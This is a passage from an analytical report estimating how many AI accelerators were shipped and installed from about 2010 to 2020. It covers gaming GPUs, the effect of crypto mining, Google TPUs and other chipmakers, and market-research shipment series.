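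The change implies that commercial use of gaming cards was already large enough to matter to Nvidia. A spokesperson told The Register that the company wanted to discourage "misuse" of the cards in large-scale business settings. One commercial user, Sakura, had been renting out servers with Titan X cards and suspended new rentals in December 2017. However, neither the clause nor the Sakura case shows how many gaming cards were in data centers.

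The clause may also have affected the data-center series. A company that bought Teslas in 2018 instead of more GeForce cards added to Data Center revenue, even if its demand for AI hardware had not changed. Some of the growth in Data Center revenue in fiscal 2019 could therefore have come from buyers switching product lines.

Universities probably changed their habits less, because Nvidia said it did not intend to stop non-commercial research below data-center scale, and the licence does not define "data center". The clause was still in the licence in July 2026.

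### How many cards could have run AI

Nvidia's counts of GPUs that can run CUDA, its system for general-purpose programs on GPUs, provide an upper limit on the number of gaming cards used for AI. The 2014–15 deck puts shipments at 487 million. The Next Platform reported 100 million for 2008 and 576 million for the spring of 2015. Teslas made up 450,000 of the 576 million, or less than 0.1 per cent.

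The 487 million figure is probably older than the deck. Nvidia shipped an average of 68 million CUDA-capable GPUs a year between 2008 and 2015, so the last 89 million would have taken about 16 months. The deck's figure of 2 million CUDA downloads also looks old, since The Next Platform counted more than 3 million by spring 2015, about a million of them from the previous 18 months. Both comparisons suggest that the deck's numbers date from about the end of 2013.

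Both counts are running totals, not installed bases. They include cards from as early as 2006, and owners had replaced many of these by 2015. They also include laptop GPUs and cheap models that run CUDA but that nobody would choose for training a neural network.

Jon Peddie Research (JPR), a market-research firm, counts add-in boards, the separate graphics cards that fit into a computer. The 2009 and 2010 figures below come from a JPR release. The 2013 figure is from JPR's *High-end add-in boards shipments increased in 2015, while all else declined*, and the last two are from GfxSpeak's *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021*.

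| Year | Add-in boards shipped, all makers (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 75.3 |
| 2010 | 72.8 |
| 2013 | 65 |
| 2020 | 42 |
| 2021 | more than 50 |

JPR has tracked these shipments every quarter since 1987 and sells the detailed data. Its market share estimates come from proprietary models, so outsiders cannot check its methods. Its historical figures also vary slightly between releases. One gives a peak of 114 million boards in 1999, and a later one gives 116 million in 1998. This 2 per cent difference is small compared with the other errors in this record, but close agreement between two releases from the same firm does not show that either is accurate.

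Board shipment figures also don't measure how the boards were used. *JPR*, a release from the firm reposted by AleksandarK, lists desktop PCs, workstations, servers, mining farms and scientific instruments among the machines that contain the boards. Because servers are on that list, adding JPR's boards to a count of data-center GPUs could count some cards twice. Board shipments fell by 42 per cent between 2010 and 2020 while AI use of GPUs grew rapidly, so the shipment trend is no guide to AI use either.

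### How mining distorts the figures

Cryptocurrency mining is another problem for 2017 and 2018. In mining, computers compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and earns new coins. By 2017 Bitcoin miners used specialized chips, but miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mainly used GPUs.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) found that Nvidia had information showing that mining was a significant factor in the growth of its gaming revenue, but did not disclose this in its quarterly reports for the second and third quarters of fiscal 2018 (roughly May to October 2017). Gaming revenue rose 52 per cent year on year in the second quarter and 25 per cent in the third. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

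The order gives no figure for the cards that miners bought. According to the order, Nvidia could not track which gaming GPUs went to miners, and staff had to estimate the effect from assumptions. Nvidia also sold a separate line of processors for mining, but it reported that revenue under sales to computer manufacturers. Mining sales should therefore have had little direct effect on Data Center revenue.

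According to the SEC, mining had no meaningful effect on demand for Nvidia's GPUs before fiscal 2018, so figures for calendar 2016 need little correction. Mining continued to distort shipment figures after the boom because retailers and wholesalers had ordered too many boards in early 2018. In comments collected in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Jon Peddie Research*, Jon Peddie expected the surplus to depress sales into the second quarter of 2019. Shipments therefore exceeded users' purchases in early 2018 and probably fell below them for some time afterwards.

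### An estimate of the mining stock

The speed of the Ethereum network gives a rough count of the cards mining it. If *H* is the network's total hash rate, in guesses per second, and *h* is the rate of a typical card, the number of cards is

$$N=\frac{H}{h}$$

Analysts infer the hash rate, *H*, from the difficulty of the guessing because they can't measure it directly. This works because the network adjusts the difficulty to keep adding a block of transactions about every 13 seconds (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*). McDonald found that two widely used sources differed by 4 to 8 per cent in some periods but roughly agreed in 2018. The rate was close to 250 trillion guesses per second (TH/s) in August 2018, according to ForkLog's *Ethereum hash rate hits all-time high*.

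For *h*, *Cryptocurrency Egalitarianism* (Karakostas, Kiayias and colleagues, 2019) lists mining machines whose cards ran at about 20 million guesses per second (MH/s) for Nvidia's GTX 1060 and 30 MH/s for AMD's RX 580. At those rates, 250 TH/s required 12.5 million GTX 1060s or 8.3 million RX 580s.

McDonald's energy figures give a similar result. He estimates that the network used 9.9 terawatt-hours in 2018, an average of 1.13 gigawatts. His median card drew 109 watts, or about 145 watts with power-supply losses and other overheads, which implies an average of 7.8 million cards. Both methods start from the hash rate, so the comparison mainly checks the assumed speed per card.

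A few million more cards mined other coins, while specialized chips reduced the number of GPUs needed for Ethereum. McDonald reports one miner whose specialized machines had a median speed of 374 MH/s, equal to about 12 RX 580s.

Investors who sued Nvidia over its mining disclosures arrived at a higher number. In their complaint, reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), their consultants divided the growth in hash rate between May 2017 and mid-2018 by the speed of a GTX 1060 for three cryptocurrencies:

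| Coin | Growth in hash rate | Rate per card | Cards (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 269 TH/s | 22.5 MH/s | 12.0 |
| Zcash | 714 MH/s | 300 H/s | 2.4 |
| Monero | 990 MH/s | 390 H/s | 2.5 |

The total is 16.9 million cards from all makers. The consultants chose the GTX 1060 because it gave the lowest estimate of Nvidia's revenue, but its low speed raises the estimated number of cards. If every Ethereum card had been an RX 580, the Ethereum row would fall to 9 million. The hash-rate figure also looks high, since the growth of 269 TH/s is more than the 250 TH/s that ForkLog gives for the whole network.

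JPR's estimate is far lower. Dow reported for the firm that miners bought just over 3 million boards in 2017, for $776 million. Part of the gap exists because the investors' period includes the first half of 2018. But the investors also describe an internal Nvidia slide from September 2017 showing 1.5 million GeForce cards used for mining in China alone. If the slide is accurate, those cards would equal about half of JPR's world total for the year, even though JPR named AMD as the main beneficiary. The investors' consultants, citing a later JPR study, put Nvidia's share of mining sales at about 69 per cent.

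Both sides' figures remain in dispute. A judge allowed the investors to proceed as a class in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NVIDIA Investors Gain Class Status in Crypto Mining Suit* (2026). A reasonable range for the number of cards mining Ethereum in August 2018 is 8 to 12 million. JPR's 3 million is hard to reconcile with the network's speed unless miners already owned several million cards or bought most of their cards in 2018.

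Mining on this scale would inflate any estimate that assumes a fixed share of gaming cards ran AI. At a share of 1 per cent, 10 million mining cards would add 100,000 nonexistent AI cards to the estimate, mostly in 2017 and 2018. Any such estimate should subtract the mining cards before applying the share.

### What a small AI share would add

Shipment figures do not show what share of gaming cards was used for AI. A survey of laboratories, or a count of the hardware named in research papers, would measure it more directly, though both would mostly miss commercial users such as Sakura's customers. The table instead shows what a share of 0.1 or 1 per cent would add. The board totals include cards used for mining and AMD cards, which cannot run CUDA.

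| Pool | 0.1% | 1% | Nvidia's data-center GPUs, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 million CUDA-capable GPUs shipped by spring 2015 | 576,000 | 5.8 million | 450,000 shipped by March 2015 |
| 65 million boards shipped in 2013 | 65,000 | 650,000 | about 115,000 a year in fiscal 2014 and 2015, at $2,000 each |
| 42 million boards shipped in 2020 | 42,000 | 420,000 | 331,000 to 1,085,000 in fiscal 2020 |

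Even if only 0.1 per cent of gaming cards had been used for AI, including them would have more than doubled the number of cards in 2015. By 2020, the same share would have added 4 to 13 per cent to a year's data-center shipments. A record limited to data-center GPUs therefore misses a larger proportion of the cards used for AI at the start of the decade and probably overstates growth.

The size of this error depends on the share of boards that went to AI. Annual data-center shipments rose about 4.5-fold between the last two rows of the table, taking 520,000 as a middle estimate for fiscal 2020. If 0.1 per cent of boards went to AI in both periods, the combined total rose about threefold. If 1 per cent did, it rose by only about a fifth. The share probably rose as AI research expanded, which would make the overstatement smaller.

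Nvidia's estimates of the number of GPU programmers suggest that 1 per cent is too high. The Next Platform reported in 2017 that Nvidia counted 511,000 GPU developers worldwide, more than 11 times as many as in 2012. One card for each of them would be about 0.09 per cent of the 576 million. Reaching 1 per cent would require about 11 cards per developer, and many developers worked on scientific simulation or other software rather than AI. Companies that rented out gaming cards would raise the share, but probably not tenfold. For the middle of the decade, 0.1 per cent is a more plausible upper estimate than 1 per cent.

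Early in the decade, a gaming card could add about as much FP32 compute to the installed total as a Tesla of the same generation. By 2017, a GTX 1080 Ti added far less FP16 compute than a V100 because it had no tensor cores.

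## Google's TPUs and other chips with few sales figures

Nvidia's accounts cover only its own chips, and the largest gap this leaves is probably Google's TPU. Google designed the TPU for its own data centers and, from early 2018, also rented it out through its cloud service. It did not sell the chips, so there is no sales revenue that an analyst could divide by a price to estimate the number of chips. Google's purchases of Nvidia GPUs are a poor guide to its computing capacity, because *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 90 per cent of the company's training ran on TPUs.

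### What Google disclosed about its TPUs

Google has usually described a TPU only after deploying it. It deployed the first version (v1) in 2015 and made it public in May 2016 in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016), which also reported that more than 100 Google teams were using machine learning. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) described the chip in technical detail a year later. The number of v1 chips became public in July 2024, when *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024) quoted Andy Swing, a Google hardware engineer, as saying that the team had expected to build fewer than 10,000 and ended up building over 100,000.

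The table lists the main disclosures for each version. A pod is a group of TPUs linked by a dedicated network so they can work on one task. *A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2020) dates the first training TPU, the v2, to 2017. The v3 and v4 rows are based on Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues.

| Version | Deployed | Peak per chip | Chips in a full pod | Peak of a full pod | Statement on numbers |
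|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (inference only) | 2015 | 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second | no pods | n/a | over 100,000 built |
| v2 | 2017 | 46 TFLOPS | 256 | 12,000 TFLOPS | none |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 TFLOPS | 1,024 | 126,000 TFLOPS | none |
| v4 | 2020 | 275 TFLOPS | 4,096 | 1.13 million TFLOPS | "dozens" of supercomputers by 2023 |

The v2 to v4 speeds are for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google uses for machine learning, so they are comparable with Nvidia's FP16 tensor speeds. A v3's peak speed was almost the same as a V100's (123 against 125 TFLOPS), and a v4's was nearly 90% of an A100's.

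The v1 total is the table's only direct count of chips. It has no end date, and "over 100,000" sets no upper limit. Google may also have retired some v1s before it built the last ones, so the total may exceed the number in use at any one time. If Google built most of its v1s between 2015 and 2017, they would add 13 to 20 per cent to the 500,000 to 775,000 Teslas that Nvidia may have sold in fiscal 2016 to 2018.

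The v1's contribution to installed compute depends on how 8-bit integer operations are counted. At 92 trillion operations per second each, 100,000 chips had a combined peak of 9.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The v1 could not do floating-point arithmetic, so it would count as zero in a record kept in FLOP/s. If two 8-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation, the v1s supplied 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that Epoch AI estimates for all Nvidia data-center chips at the end of 2017. That comparison overstates the v1's usefulness, because the chip could not train models and could not serve every trained model well. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google’s TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) lists among Google's lessons that some inference tasks need floating point. The safest treatment is to list the v1s separately, in 8-bit operations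 per second.

### Why pod sizes give only a lower bound

A pod's size is the number of chips Google could connect in it, and doesn't show how many pods Google had. One full v2 pod and one full v3 pod together contain 1,280 chips, about 1 per cent of the v1 total. Google probably built many times more than that, since v1 had exceeded its forecast tenfold.

Pod counts also leave out chips that worked alone or in small groups. These include every v1 and possibly the v4i, an inference chip that Google was using by February 2020, more than two years before it offered the v4 to cloud customers. Google has not published the number of v4i chips.

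The lower bound for the v4 is even weaker because of how Google installed the chips. A v3 pod could not run until workers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and their cables, so a late delivery of one part could leave a thousand shipped chips idle. For the v4, Google used optical switches that can route signals around missing or broken parts, so it could start using each block of 64 chips as soon as that block was ready. The statement that the v4 went into production in 2020 therefore implies only that at least 64 chips were in use that year, although the full design had 4,096.

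The figure of "dozens" of v4 supercomputers, eight of them for cloud customers, is of little use for estimating installed compute in 2020, because it dates from 2023 and Google may have installed most of them in 2021 and 2022. Two dozen complete supercomputers would have about 98,000 chips and a peak of 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

### A ceiling from Google's electricity use

Google's electricity use gives a rough upper limit on how many TPUs it was running. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that machine learning used 10 to 15 per cent of the company's total electricity in one measured week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. That share includes all TPUs and GPUs with their servers and networks, the CPUs that ran inference, and overheads such as cooling.

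Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours in 2020. If the April share held all year, machine learning took 1.5 to 2.3 terawatt-hours, an average of 175 to 263 megawatts. The number of TPUs that this could supply is

$$N_{\max}=\frac{E\times m}{T\times w\times u}$$

where *E* is Google's electricity use for the year, *m* is the share for machine learning, *T* is the number of hours in the year, *w* is the average power per chip and *u* is the data center's overhead factor, about 1.10 at Google.

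*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports a measured average of 208 watts per v2 for *w*, including the chip's share of the host computer, memory, fans and network. At that rate, Google's machine-learning electricity could have run 770,000 to 1.15 million v2s. The v3 averaged 220 watts in production, excluding its host, so the same electricity could have run 720,000 to 1.09 million v3s.

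The true number of v2s and v3s was probably well below this ceiling, because v1s, GPUs and CPUs used some of the same electricity. Patterson and colleagues add that they probably overestimated the CPU part, since some of the software libraries they tracked also did other work. However, an idle v3 draws only 123 watts, so a fleet that was often idle could have exceeded this ceiling. About a million chips is therefore a reasonable but not strict upper limit for 2020.

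The same measurements show why electricity use cannot serve as a proxy for compute. Machine learning accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of the floating-point operations at Google but used at most 15 per cent of the energy. An estimate that assumed the same computing speed per watt across Google's data centers would miss most of the company's AI capacity.

### Whether TPUs matched Nvidia's chips

Epoch AI left TPUs out of its 2025 estimate of Nvidia's installed compute because it lacked data, but noted that they may provide a comparable total. That comparison is for the stock in 2025, and Epoch AI gave no calculation for it. If TPUs had already matched the total compute of Nvidia's chips in 2020, a record without TPUs would include only half of Google's and Nvidia's combined compute.

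The electricity ceiling can be used to test this for the spring of 2020, when Nvidia's chips totalled about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in Epoch AI's series. Google would have needed about 680,000 TPU v3s to match that. Excluding their host computers, these would have drawn about 165 megawatts with overheads, or 63 to 94 per cent of all the electricity Google used for machine learning. With v2s alone, Google could have reached at most about 60 per cent of Nvidia's total.

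Parity in early 2020 was therefore possible, but only if v3s made up most of Google's fleet. The TPU total was more likely somewhat below Nvidia's. Any error in the Nvidia estimate also affects this comparison. The v4 would have made parity easier later, since it had more than twice the v3's peak performance and drew less power.

Leaving out TPUs also affects growth rates. If the stock of TPUs rose from nothing in 2014 to equal Nvidia's in 2020, the combined stock grew by twice the factor that Nvidia's did over those six years, or about 12 per cent a year on top of Nvidia's growth.

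### Why Broadcom's revenue cannot fill the gap

For recent years, analysts estimate TPU numbers from the accounts of Broadcom, the chip company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from the manufacturer TSMC. Google pays Broadcom for each TPU, so Broadcom's revenue includes TPU sales.

Epoch AI starts with the AI chip revenue that Broadcom reports each quarter, which came to $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Broadcom has said that custom AI processors make up 65 to 70 per cent of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and networking chips the rest. Epoch AI then subtracts about $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

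Epoch AI divides this by a modelled price. It adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and then applies an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin:

$$p=\frac{c}{1-g}$$

where *c* is the production cost and *g* is the gross margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a margin of 60 per cent. For the v4, Epoch AI estimates a cost of $1,100 to $1,500 and a price of $2,700 to $4,500.

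An analyst cannot repeat this for 2016 to 2020 because Broadcom did not report AI revenue in those years. They would also need new cost estimates for the TPU v1, v2 and v3, because Epoch AI's price model begins with the v4i and v4. They would have to guess the margin, since Epoch AI's evidence on it starts in 2023.

The published analyst figures come from later years. TipRanks' *Broadcom rallies as analysts remain bullish about its Q2 results* quotes JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur, who put Broadcom's revenue from custom chips for cloud companies at $2 billion in one year and expected $3 billion in the next, apparently 2022 and 2023. *Broadcom’s Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, August 2023) ranked Broadcom second to Nvidia in AI chip revenue, with several billion dollars of sales.

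Projecting these figures back to 2020 gives a wide range. If the $2 billion was for 2022, revenue in 2020 would have been $1.4 billion at 20 per cent annual growth or $500 million at 100 per cent. Those revenues would equal about 150,000 to 600,000 chips at $2,300 to $3,400 each, Epoch AI's median prices for the v4i and v4. Sur's figure also includes Broadcom's custom chips for other cloud companies, so this range may be too high.

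A backward projection of Broadcom's revenue deserves less confidence than Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which had much better evidence behind it and was still about 1.8 times the number Amazon later disclosed. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from data-center construction and analyst reports that Amazon had 2.5 million of these chips. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

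### Intel, AMD and Microsoft

Intel's Xeon Phi was a processor with dozens of small cores, sold mainly for scientific computing. The Next Platform notes that Intel was shipping it between 2015 and 2017, but gives no unit figures. The best lower bound comes from China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013, which had 48,000 Xeon Phis, more than two and a half times the number of Teslas in Titan. Omitting the Xeon Phi therefore leaves a significant gap in a count of all accelerators for the middle of the decade. The gap in AI compute is smaller, because most of these chips ran simulations.

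AMD was Nvidia's only large rival in gaming cards, but it sold few GPUs for data centers. The Next Platform writes that AMD "didn't ship very many" between 2015 and 2022, and that Nvidia had more than 95 per cent of the data-center GPU market for the four years up to 2023. Nvidia shipped between 331,000 and 1,085,000 data-center GPUs in fiscal 2020. If it already had that share then, all its rivals together shipped fewer than about 17,000 on the low estimate, or 57,000 on the high one.

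AMD's accounts can't be used to narrow down its data-center GPU sales because, according to Epoch AI, the company reports them together with its server CPUs. Epoch AI says the first firm information on GPU revenue is a statement that it exceeded $5 billion in 2024. AMD's share in the 2010s was so small that even a large relative error in its numbers would barely change a total for the decade.

Microsoft instead used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It tested them in 1,632 servers for its Bing search engine in 2014, and from late 2015 it put one in nearly every new server in its Azure cloud. Counting Azure servers would greatly overstate the amount of AI hardware, however, because these FPGAs mainly handled network traffic. Some also ran neural networks, but Microsoft did not publish how many. An FPGA's peak speed also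 depends on the circuit that engineers load onto it, so a record in FLOP/s should list FPGAs separately or leave them out.

### Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

Amazon and Huawei also entered the market for data-center AI chips near the end of the decade. Amazon made its first Inferentia chip available to cloud customers in December 2019. Huawei launched the first chips in its Ascend line in 2018 and the larger Ascend 910 in 2019. Neither company's early volumes are known.

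Epoch AI starts its estimates for Amazon's and Huawei's chips in 2024, because there is little evidence for earlier years and it presumes that volumes were low. Even the 2024 estimates vary widely. Those for Amazon's older chips (Inferentia and the first Trainium) range from about 200,000 to about 1 million. Those for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 200,000, reported by the Financial Times, to 450,000, from the research firm SemiAnalysis and the broker Bernstein. Projecting either range back four or five years would have no real evidence to support it.

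Cambricon, a Beijing company that spun out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2016, reports its sales more exactly than any other maker in this section. According to its 2025 annual report, it made 127,673 units that year and sold 117,436. Epoch AI calculates from the growth rates in the same report that Cambricon sold 38,943 units in 2024.

Cambricon listed its shares in Shanghai in 2020, so its listing prospectus is the natural place to look for similar counts from the 2010s. Auditors may not have verified any unit figures there, since audits normally cover financial statements rather than units sold. A total could also mix very different products. Of the 38,943 units in 2024, Epoch AI assigns about 25,000 to the company's main data-center chip, at about 46,600 yuan each, and about 13,900 to small chips for other devices, at about 470 yuan each. Treating every unit as a data-center chip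 would have overstated the number of data-center chips by 56 per cent.

If Cambricon sold only about 25,000 data-center chips in 2024, its sales before 2021 were probably too low to noticeably affect a worldwide total that includes Nvidia and Google. Those sales matter more for a record of Chinese-designed chips, where Huawei's numbers are missing.

| Maker and chip | Years within the decade | Kind of disclosure | What exists |
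|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v1 | from 2015 | engineer's statement in 2024 | lower bound: 100,000 built |
| Google TPU v2 and v3 | from 2017 and 2018 | technical papers, electricity use | lower bound: 1,280; rough ceiling: about 1 million in 2020 |
| Google TPU v4i | 2020 | technical paper | nothing |
| Google TPU v4 | 2020 | technical paper | lower bound: 64 |
| Intel Xeon Phi | 2012 to 2017 | specification of one supercomputer | lower bound: 48,000 |
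| AMD data-center GPUs | 2010 to 2020 | trade-press estimate of Nvidia's share | estimate: fewer than 17,000 to 57,000 a year around 2019, with other rivals |
| Microsoft FPGAs | from 2014 | company's account of a test | lower bound: 1,632, mostly for search |
| Amazon Inferentia | from 2019 | no volumes for these years | nothing |
| Huawei Ascend | from 2018 | no volumes for these years | nothing |
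| Cambricon | from 2016 | company filings | exact counts for 2024 and 2025; no established count for the decade |

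## Market-research estimates of shipments

Market-research firms sell estimates that fill some of these gaps, including figures for chips whose makers publish no sales. The main series come from International Data Corporation (IDC) and Omdia. Most of their data are available only to paying customers, and much of what is public comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory that uses both firms' data to estimate the electricity use of data centers.

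### How analysts estimate units

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) describes how market-research analysts estimate shipments. They ask server makers what they are building and plan to build, and collect data on supply and investment at foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. They also track production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in the most powerful AI chips, and check their assumptions with industry experts.

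This evidence does not give a complete count, so analysts also estimate total accelerator revenue and convert it into units by modeling each product's average selling price and the mix of products sold each quarter. Their estimates therefore depend on price and mix, as estimates from Nvidia's accounts do, but market-research firms have the advantage of private information from server makers and suppliers.

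Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, published a worked estimate of the number of Nvidia data-center GPUs sold for machine learning in 2016. It attributed about $300 million of Nvidia's data-center sales to HPC and other uses, which left about $500 million for machine learning. It put the average price of a board at $2,500 to $5,000, based largely on resale prices. With one GPU per board, that gives 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs.

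The price range alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of two, and the revenue figure may be too high. The Next Platform estimated that Tesla GPUs made up about three-quarters of Data Center revenue at the end of fiscal 2017. If that share held all year and half of Tesla sales went to HPC, machine learning accounted for about $311 million of the year's $830 million in Data Center revenue. At Deloitte's prices, that would be 62,000 to 124,000 GPUs.

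SemiAnalysis uses a method that can reveal a wrong price. According to its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, SemiAnalysis uses foundry orders, packaging bookings and memory plans to calculate how many units of each product the supply chain could produce. It tracks actual shipments separately, then reconciles the two counts.

Memory and packaging data are less useful for the late 2010s, because only Nvidia's most powerful data-center cards used HBM and advanced packaging. The cheaper data-center cards used the same ordinary graphics memory as gaming cards, so production figures for that memory are little help in estimating how many cards went into data centers.

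Smith and colleagues note that custom chips such as the TPU are hard to count even with this method, because neither their makers nor their users usually publish volumes.

### Coverage and access

None of the main accelerator series starts before 2015. IDC's server tracker goes back to 2003, but it counts whole servers. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses it to estimate US shipments at 2.8 million to 3.4 million servers a year from the mid-2000s to 2016. Those totals do not show how many of the servers held GPUs.

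IDC classifies servers as accelerated or non-accelerated. Under the rules reprinted in insideHPC's *IDC* (2025), a server counts as non-accelerated if its owner bought the accelerators directly from a chip vendor and installed them. The accelerated total would exclude, for example, ordinary servers to which a university added GPUs this way. If IDC used the same rule in the 2010s, its count of accelerated servers would be too low for any period when such machines were common.

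The earliest chip series is a model by Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers that starts in 2015. The GPU estimates that Berkeley Lab obtained from IDC start in 2017, and those from Omdia start in 2019. SemiAnalysis's data go back only to 2021, although another description of them, *Accelerator Industry Model*, gives 2023 as the first year. SemiAnalysis's list of Nvidia products begins with the A100, so subscribers could not use it to count V100s or T4s.

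| Series | First year | What it counts | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC server tracker | 2003 | servers | paid; free releases give revenue and growth |
| Rakers model | 2015 | data-center GPUs worldwide, for any use | chart and table published by The Next Platform |
| IDC AI processor data | 2017 | data-center GPUs shipped to the US | paid; Berkeley Lab published a summary |
| Omdia | 2019 | GPUs and custom chips worldwide | paid; some revenue totals are public |
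| SemiAnalysis | 2021 | AI chips by product and quarter | paid |

Berkeley Lab bought its data from IDC and received free access to Omdia's paid products. SemiAnalysis sells its model to institutions separately from its newsletter subscription. IDC releases some results for free. For example, Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) reported for IDC that server makers' revenue reached $166.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and that unit shipments grew 15.4 per cent. But IDC generally keeps its server forecast private, according to The Next Platform's *How Long Before AI Servers Take Over The Market?*.

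### Published figures for 2016 to 2020

The most useful public unit count is IDC's estimate for the United States. Shehabi and colleagues report annual shipments of about 0.5 million data-center GPUs or fewer from 2017 to 2019, with little change over the period. Rapid growth began in 2021. The 2017 to 2019 estimate is a single rounded figure, so it doesn't give a separate count for each year. It also excludes TPUs and other custom chips, because the IDC dataset covered only GPUs.

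The flat trend is surprising, since Nvidia's Data Center revenue rose about 55 per cent between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2020. Either the average revenue per GPU rose by about half, or most of the growth in units was outside the US. The V100 could have raised the average, but growing sales of the cheaper T4 would have lowered it again by the end of 2019.

Omdia's public figures give revenue rather than units. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia has 80% share of AI processors, Omdia says, except…* reports that Omdia estimated Nvidia's revenue from AI processors for data centers at $1.8 billion in 2019 and $3.2 billion in 2020. These amounts are about 60 and 64 per cent of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in the corresponding fiscal years, excluding Mellanox. They are consistent with The Next Platform's inference that AI made up well over half of data-center compute sales by early 2020.

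Omdia valued the whole market at $4 billion in 2020, which leaves about $800 million for all other makers. It ranked Xilinx, a maker of reconfigurable chips, second and Google third. If the ranking follows revenue, Google's TPUs were worth at most half of the $800 million, or $400 million. At Epoch AI's median prices, that would be about 174,000 v4i chips at $2,300 each or 118,000 v4 chips at $3,400 each.

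This is lower than most of the 150,000 to 600,000 range obtained by projecting Broadcom's revenue back to 2020. Neither estimate is strong. Google did not sell its TPUs, so Omdia must have assigned them a value, and a low value would reduce Google's share even if the number of chips stayed the same.

Omdia's totals also depend heavily on whether they include CPUs. Omdia excludes them by counting only chips with "distinct subsystems dedicated to AI processing". Its principal analyst, Jonathan Cassell, told Fierce Sensors that CPUs were the most widely used chips for speeding up AI in data centers, and that Intel would have ranked ahead of Nvidia in 2020 if Omdia had counted them. An earlier Omdia report did include CPUs and gave them the majority of the market in 2019, which made the total more than twice what it would have been without them. Omdia totals are therefore comparable only if they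 use the same definition.

*Deep Learning Chipsets* (2017), by the research firm Tractica, covered a still wider market. It put revenue from chips for deep learning at $513 million in 2016 and forecast growth of 42.2 per cent a year, which implies about $730 million for 2017. A later Tractica report, summarised in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Deep Learning Chipset Market to Reach $66.3 Billion by 2025*, put 2017 revenue at $1.6 billion, more than twice as much. The difference could come partly from faster growth than forecast and partly from a change in scope, since the later report included chips in mobile devices.

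Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Deep Learning Chipset Shipments to Increase to 2.9 Billion Units Annually* gives Tractica's estimate of 164.9 million deep learning chipsets shipped in 2018. That is at least 330 times IDC's figure for data-center GPUs shipped to the US. Tractica's total must consist mainly of chips in phones and other devices, so it doesn't help in counting data-center chips.

### The Rakers model and the average price

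Rakers built his own model because he found the GPU data from IDC, Gartner, Mercury Research and other firms incomplete. The model covers worldwide shipments and revenue from 2015 to 2022, with projections to 2027. It counts every GPU sold into a data center, including those for video encoding and virtual reality. The Next Platform published the yearly values as images of a chart and a table, so anyone using the series has to copy out the numbers.

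The Next Platform observes that revenue and shipments in Rakers' model moved closely together between 2015 and 2022, which means the average price per GPU changed little. Actual prices may have been stable, or Rakers may have calculated shipments by dividing revenue by a nearly constant price, which would always make the two move together.

Figures from other sources suggest that price was about $3,900 per GPU in 2022. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023*. That was 42 per cent more than in 2022, which implies shipments of about 2.65 million that year. Karaahmetovic reports that Wells Fargo put data-center GPU revenue for 2022 at about $10.3 billion.

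TechInsights's own revenue estimate implies a somewhat higher price. *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023* (Zuhair) puts Nvidia's 2023 revenue from these GPUs at $36.2 billion, three times the 2022 level. Revenue in 2022 would then have been about $12 billion, or $4,600 per GPU.

The next table divides Nvidia's Data Center revenue by these two prices. The results show what shipments would have been if the average price had been at its 2022 level throughout, and they are not Rakers's numbers.

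| Roughly calendar year | Data Center revenue ($ million) | GPUs at $4,600 | GPUs at $3,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 339 | 74,000 | 87,000 |
| 2016 | 830 | 180,000 | 213,000 |
| 2017 | 1,930 | 420,000 | 495,000 |
| 2018 | 2,932 | 637,000 | 752,000 |
| 2019 | 2,983 | 648,000 | 765,000 |
| 2020, without Mellanox | 5,030 | 1,093,000 | 1,290,000 |

The estimates for 2019 are near the middle of the range of 331,000 to 1,085,000 based on Nvidia's 2019 price slide. They are also compatible with IDC's US figure, since 0.5 million GPUs going to the US in 2019 would be 65 to 77 per cent of the world total.

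The gap between the two columns understates the uncertainty, because both assume a constant price. If the average price had instead risen 15 per cent a year, from about $2,100 in 2017 to $4,250 in 2022, shipments in 2017 would have been about 910,000, roughly twice the figures in the table. Every entry is also somewhat too high at a given price, because Data Center revenue includes more than GPU sales.

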